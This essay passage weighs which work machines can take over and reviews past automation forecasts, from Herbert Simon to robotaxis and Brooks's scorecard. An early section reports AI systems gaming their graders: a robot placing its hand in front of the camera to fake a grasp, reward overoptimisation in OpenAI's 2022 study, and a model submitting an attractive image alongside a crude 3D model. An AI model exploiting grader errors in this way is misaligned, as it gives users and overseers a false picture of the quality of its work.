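Defenders of the boundary can reply that a list of criteria is a formalisation, so the engineers have only moved the problem from the task to the list. This is partly right. A criterion such as "the conclusion follows from the evidence" is much looser than a rule of chess, and the judge has to apply it using what it learned in its own training. But the model being trained receives only the final score, so anything the score leaves out has no effect on what it learns, just as anything Smith's missile-warning designers left out of their model had no effect on their proof.

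A grader's mistakes also matter more as a model gets better at earning high scores. Suppose each score is the true quality Q plus an independent error E, and both follow a bell curve centred on zero. Among attempts that score s, the average quality is

s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads. If quality and error vary equally, an attempt that scores 4 points above average is really only 2 points better, on average. Choosing high scores still helps in this case. It can do harm once a model learns to produce the errors deliberately. In one of the early experiments with human preferences, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was holding it. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effect in 2022, using a large network in place of human judgement.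 As they optimised a model against a smaller grader, the large network's score rose at first and then fell, even though the grader's score kept rising.

Current models still produce work that looks better than it is. For one architecture project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a crude and misshapen 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would reward, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one experienced user's impression, and he could not see how OpenAI trained the model.

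People game criteria too. Some teachers drill their pupils on the answers to a test, and schools respond by changing the questions and sending inspectors. Engineers can hide some criteria from the model, revise the list and have people check a sample of the work. These checks cost money and won't catch everything, but they make gaming only a practical limit wherever people can recognise bad work by looking closely. Where people can't tell good work from bad, or disagree about what they want, no grader can settle the matter, and human workers have the same difficulty.

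### Which limit has moved faster

Nobody seems to have compared this limit directly with the physical one, and the available scores come from very different tests:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent at launch) | 15.8% (Fable 5) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Three short, repeated jobs by real robots | 64% (GEN-0) | 99% (GEN-1) | Generalist AI, the developer |
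| RoboDojo, a simulated robot with two arms | 27.6% (Fable 5.1) | 64.9% (Fable 5.2) | Anthropic, the developer |

The RoboDojo figures, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, are remarkable because Fable is a general-purpose model. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that the model did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. But a simulated robot avoids many of the difficulties of touch and friction.

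Whether the freelance score or the simulated robot's score improved more depends on the measure. The freelance score grew more than sixfold but gained only 13 percentage points, while the robot's score little more than doubled but gained 37 points. The physical limit has probably moved faster over the past year, since robots have gone from needing data for each new place to finishing over half their chores in strangers' homes. But the evidence for robots is weaker, because companies mostly tested their own, while outsiders judged the freelance projects.

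The robots' gains also came on jobs with results that are easy to check. A box is either folded or not, and Figure could measure the distance between a towel's corners. Looking after a frail person combines the physical limit with the difficulty of scoring, and none of these tests comes close to it. A company could start by applying the freelance standard to housework. After a robot tidied a home, the residents would say whether they would have accepted the work from a paid cleaner, without seeing the company's own score. If they rejected half of the jobs the company had counted as successes, as METR's maintainers did with code, then part of the apparent progress against the physical limit would come from choosing work that is easy to score.

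## How earlier predictions about the boundary turned out

People have been predicting since the 1950s which work computers would take over. Someone who used the boundary to make these predictions would have expected machines to succeed at a task if people could write down its steps and say exactly what counts as success, and to fail otherwise. Many predictions of both kinds can now be checked.

### Herbert Simon's forecasts

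Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, drew the line in much the same place. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes their lecture from that year at length. They called a problem well structured if people can formulate it explicitly in numbers and solve it with a known, feasible computation. Most of an executive's problems, they said, are not like this. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and nobody can put a number on how good a school system is. But they thought computers had begun to solve such problems with rules of thumb, and Simon predicted four results within ten years:

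| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since 1933 |
| A computer would write music that critics valued | In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a program's piece for real Bach |
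| Most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, or of statements about them | This has not happened |

Counting the middle two entries as fulfilled is generous to Simon, because a person had already stated the conjecture and a concert audience is not a panel of critics. Even so, three of the four results arrived about thirty years late. William Rapaport, the critic of Landgrebe and Smith, emailed Simon to ask for the source of the chess forecast. In his reply, part of *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is defensible if the question is whether a computer could ever do these things, but not for a company that had relied on the 1967 date.

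Herbert A. Simon made a bolder forecast that failed completely. In a 1965 book, he claimed that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, according to his entry in AGIRecord, an online tracker of AI forecasts.

Yet Simon had been much more careful in a 1960 essay about how companies would work in 1985. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains that Simon expected people to remain relatively best at flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands flexibly, and moving over rough ground. That described 1985 well. It still holds fairly well for hands and legs, but language models have made people's advantage in problem-solving much less secure.

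Langlois also predicted that, whatever AI turned out to be capable of, it would still make economic sense to build narrow machines for well-defined tasks and leave ambiguous or surprising situations to people. That prediction looks weaker now that companies train one large model and adapt it to many jobs.

### Chess, ping-pong and Go

The rules of chess are complete, so the boundary gives no reason to think a computer can't play it well. Dreyfus's doubts about chess came instead from his view that strong players see at once which part of the board matters, whereas a program has to search through far too many possible moves. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he pointed out that a ten-year-old novice had beaten an early program. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. He maintained that he had only been describing the programs of 1965, not setting a permanent limit.

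Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was probably right that people don't play chess this way, but the machine didn't have to play as people do. His doubts about ping-pong also turned out to be wrong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against human players, although it lost every match against the most advanced players.

Complete rules are also a poor guide to when computers will master a task. Programs played Go badly for decades, although its rules were just as formal then. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo did it 19 years later.

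### Driving in traffic

In the early 1960s, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser said that people often don't know how they classify what they see, because the basis is "too complex to be specified explicitly". Burck (1964), who quoted them in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, took it for granted that researchers would have to specify that basis anyway for a machine to do the same.

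Forty years later, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied this idea to jobs in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They contrasted arithmetic, which follows known rules, with tasks whose rules nobody can work out. Their examples of such tasks included driving a truck in traffic, because the driver has to interpret a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. They found it hard to imagine a set of rules for turning left across oncoming cars.

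Early evidence seemed to support the predictions. In March 2004 the American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about seven miles of a course roughly twenty times as long. But in October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a mock city course with other traffic. By October 2020 Waymo was offering the public rides without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix.

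Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist, uses driving to show that economists who divide jobs into tasks have often underestimated machines. He notes that Levy and Murnane, writing with David Autor in 2003, said only that driving could not be "readily" automated. Later accounts tended to drop that qualification. In 2005, for example, MIT News' *Computers won't replace human capacity problem solving workplace authors write* described non-routine work as the kind that computers cannot do.

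Levy and Murnane correctly predicted that nobody would write out the rules of driving, but they mistakenly assumed that a machine needed them. Their forecast has still been quite good as career advice, since someone who became a truck driver in 2004 has had more than twenty years of work, and people still drive nearly all trucks.

### The robotaxi dates of 2016 to 2020

The companies that expected driving to be automated quickly made worse predictions than the economists, and none of the following three came true. In 2016 Ford said that in 2021 it would mass-produce a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel or pedals. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote that year that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

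Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions by executives, which he has left unchanged since 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled. His standard is strict, and he doesn't accept a car as self-driving if it can call a person for help. By a looser standard, the Phoenix service arrived at about the promised time. The executives were wrong mainly about how quickly a working service would spread and how much human support it would need.

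Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, explains why forecasters make this mistake. He separates four processes:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Excitement about it can spread within months.
- Deployment on a large scale typically takes another twenty years or more even for software, and longer for hardware.
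- Changing the whole economy takes over fifty years of large-scale deployment.

People see a demonstration, or only the excitement, and assume that deployment will move at the same speed. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, 33 years before Waymo's public service in Phoenix. When a reader suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that everybody in his earlier examples had thought so too. But he chose the examples himself and did not look for technologies that spread unusually fast, so his durations are rough averages at best.

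### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known forecast of which jobs computers could take over. Frey recalls in Aviva Investors' *The Technology Trap* (2019) that in late 2011 they noticed computers were already translating, driving cars and writing short news stories, none of which is routine work. So they asked what computers still did very badly. *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* names three bottlenecks to automation: creativity, social intelligence, and perception combined with handling objects. Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations on features such as finger dexterity and persuasion. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

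Creativity has been the weakest of the three barriers. *Machines threaten modern jobs* (2013) lists most work in the arts, media, science and engineering as low-risk, and Frey still named artists and software engineers among the relatively safe in 2019. AI models now write working code and design acceptable logos and advertisements. They have not made artists or programmers redundant, but this doesn't make the forecast right, because Frey and Osborne were estimating what the technology could do, not how many people would lose their jobs.

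Perception and handling turned out to be separate problems. Networks can now recognise most everyday objects in a photograph, but picking up the same objects is still hard for robots, especially by feel. Frey and Osborne also expected robots to reach warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes or offices. So far they have been right. Amazon's Vulcan works in warehouses and Figure's robot worked for BMW, while robots that do general housework are mostly still being tested.

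Nurses were the third group that Frey considered safe, and they have remained so. Language models can hold a sympathetic conversation, which removes part of the social bottleneck, but nurses also have to lift patients, wash them and notice what they don't mention, and no machine comes close to doing all of this.

Frey and Osborne based their list on what computers did badly in 2011, not on an argument about what people can formalise. Such a list is useful for a few years but can be very misleading once methods change. *Machines threaten modern jobs* predicted that computers would mainly replace low-paid workers with few qualifications. Since then, AI has advanced much further in writing and programming than in cleaning.

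### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well and that he had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic.

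In the latest edition, from mid-2026, Brooks closed seven more predictions early because he considered their outcomes certain. That leaves 19 open, none due before 2030. Two of the seven concern robots. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and that none would carry parcels from a van to just inside the front door. He knows of no robot that can do even one of the care tasks repeatedly.

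This format favours a cautious forecaster, because "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the thing arrives before then, and is right even if it never arrives. Brooks took more of a risk when he set a deadline, predicting that conversational programs with long-term memory would be in use by 2025. He now says he was too optimistic. He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. A stricter judge could object that language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

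How a prediction is scored matters most for robotaxis. In 2018 Brooks said that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count his prediction as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and Waymo sometimes drops riders away from their destination. A passenger might well say he was wrong, but the remote help gives more reason to leave the question open for someone who wants to know whether machines can manage without human judgement.

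Brooks had also predicted that before 2026 nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. In his mid-2026 review he wrote that this still had not happened, and that the "homes" in humanoid companies' videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's test in 30 rented homes came a few weeks later and addressed part of his complaint, but Figure scored chores, not the ability to climb steps or squeeze past furniture. Even a full demonstration that month would not have refuted his prediction, which covered only the years before 2026.

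### Forecasts that are still open

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, told reporters in March 2025 that humanoid robots were a few years, and less than five, from wide use in factories. He expected them in factories first because the work there is better defined. Brooks, who like Huang has money at stake, wrote six months later that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

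Both men could claim their forecasts were right if manufacturers put thousands of humanoids into factories at a loss by 2030. Brooks has also predicted that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He allows that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. He also expects companies to give their robots wheels, simple grippers and anything from one to three arms, but still call them humanoids. The forecasts would be easier to score in 2036 if someone defined now what counts as a humanoid, how many would amount to wide use, and whose profits matter.

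The forecasting site Metaculus fixes its criteria in advance. In July 2026 its users' combined estimate was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weak version needs a single program that can pass a conversation test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, all of which it can do on a computer. The strong version needs a system that can pass exams, solve programming problems, get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and use a robot to assemble a detailed scale model of a racing car from written instructions.

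The strong version also has a much harder conversation test, so the gap of about four years doesn't measure how much extra time the physical world will take. The forecasters seem to expect at least one robot to be able to handle small, fiddly parts by 2032. This is compatible with Brooks's estimate that dexterous hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040, because the question requires only one system to succeed.

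### How the rule would have scored

Someone who applied the rule strictly, and expected machines to do only what people can write down as steps, would have had a mixed record:

| Task | What the rule predicts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess better than the champion | Success | Done in 1997 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Failure | Done in the 2010s |
| Writing fluent prose | Failure | Done in the 2020s |
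| Driving a taxi in city traffic | Failure | Mostly done, in mapped areas and with remote helpers |
| Making a bed in an unfamiliar home | Failure | Two attempts in three, by the developer's count |
| Producing research that experts would publish | Failure | Not done in Kirgis and colleagues' two trials |
| Helping a frail person out of bed | Failure | No reliable demonstration |

If the bed is left out as undecided, the rule is right on three tasks and wrong on three, no better than a coin toss. But the exact score means little, because it depends on which tasks are in the table. Adding payroll and route planning would raise it, and adding translation and speech recognition would lower it.

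The rule's clear failures all came after about 2010, when researchers had enough recordings and computing power to train large networks. Before then it was a fairly good guide. It failed first in areas such as photographs and text, where people had already stored huge numbers of examples for other reasons. Driving took longer, and companies had to record most of the examples themselves. The predictions that still hold mostly concern work that depends on touch and force, work in which a serious mistake is unacceptable, or work whose quality takes an expert a long time to judge. Enthusiasts have repeatedly and wrongly expected these predictions to fail soon.

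Any list of past predictions, including this one, is biased towards the ones people remember. People still quote Simon's sentence about "any work a man can do", but his careful 1960 essay was neglected until Langlois drew attention to it. Sceptics list missed robotaxi dates, and enthusiasts list things that experts once called impossible. Either list can be accurate and still give a false impression of how often such forecasts fail. Vague forecasts also don't get counted as failures, because nobody can show that they were wrong.

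A fairer record would score every prediction that a defined group of people had made by a certain date. Brooks's list of executives comes close to this for self-driving cars, and so do his own predictions, because he has not changed their wording since 2018. Nobody seems to have done this for claims about what machines will never do. Such claims rarely come with a date, and without one a claim can be proved wrong but never marked as correct.
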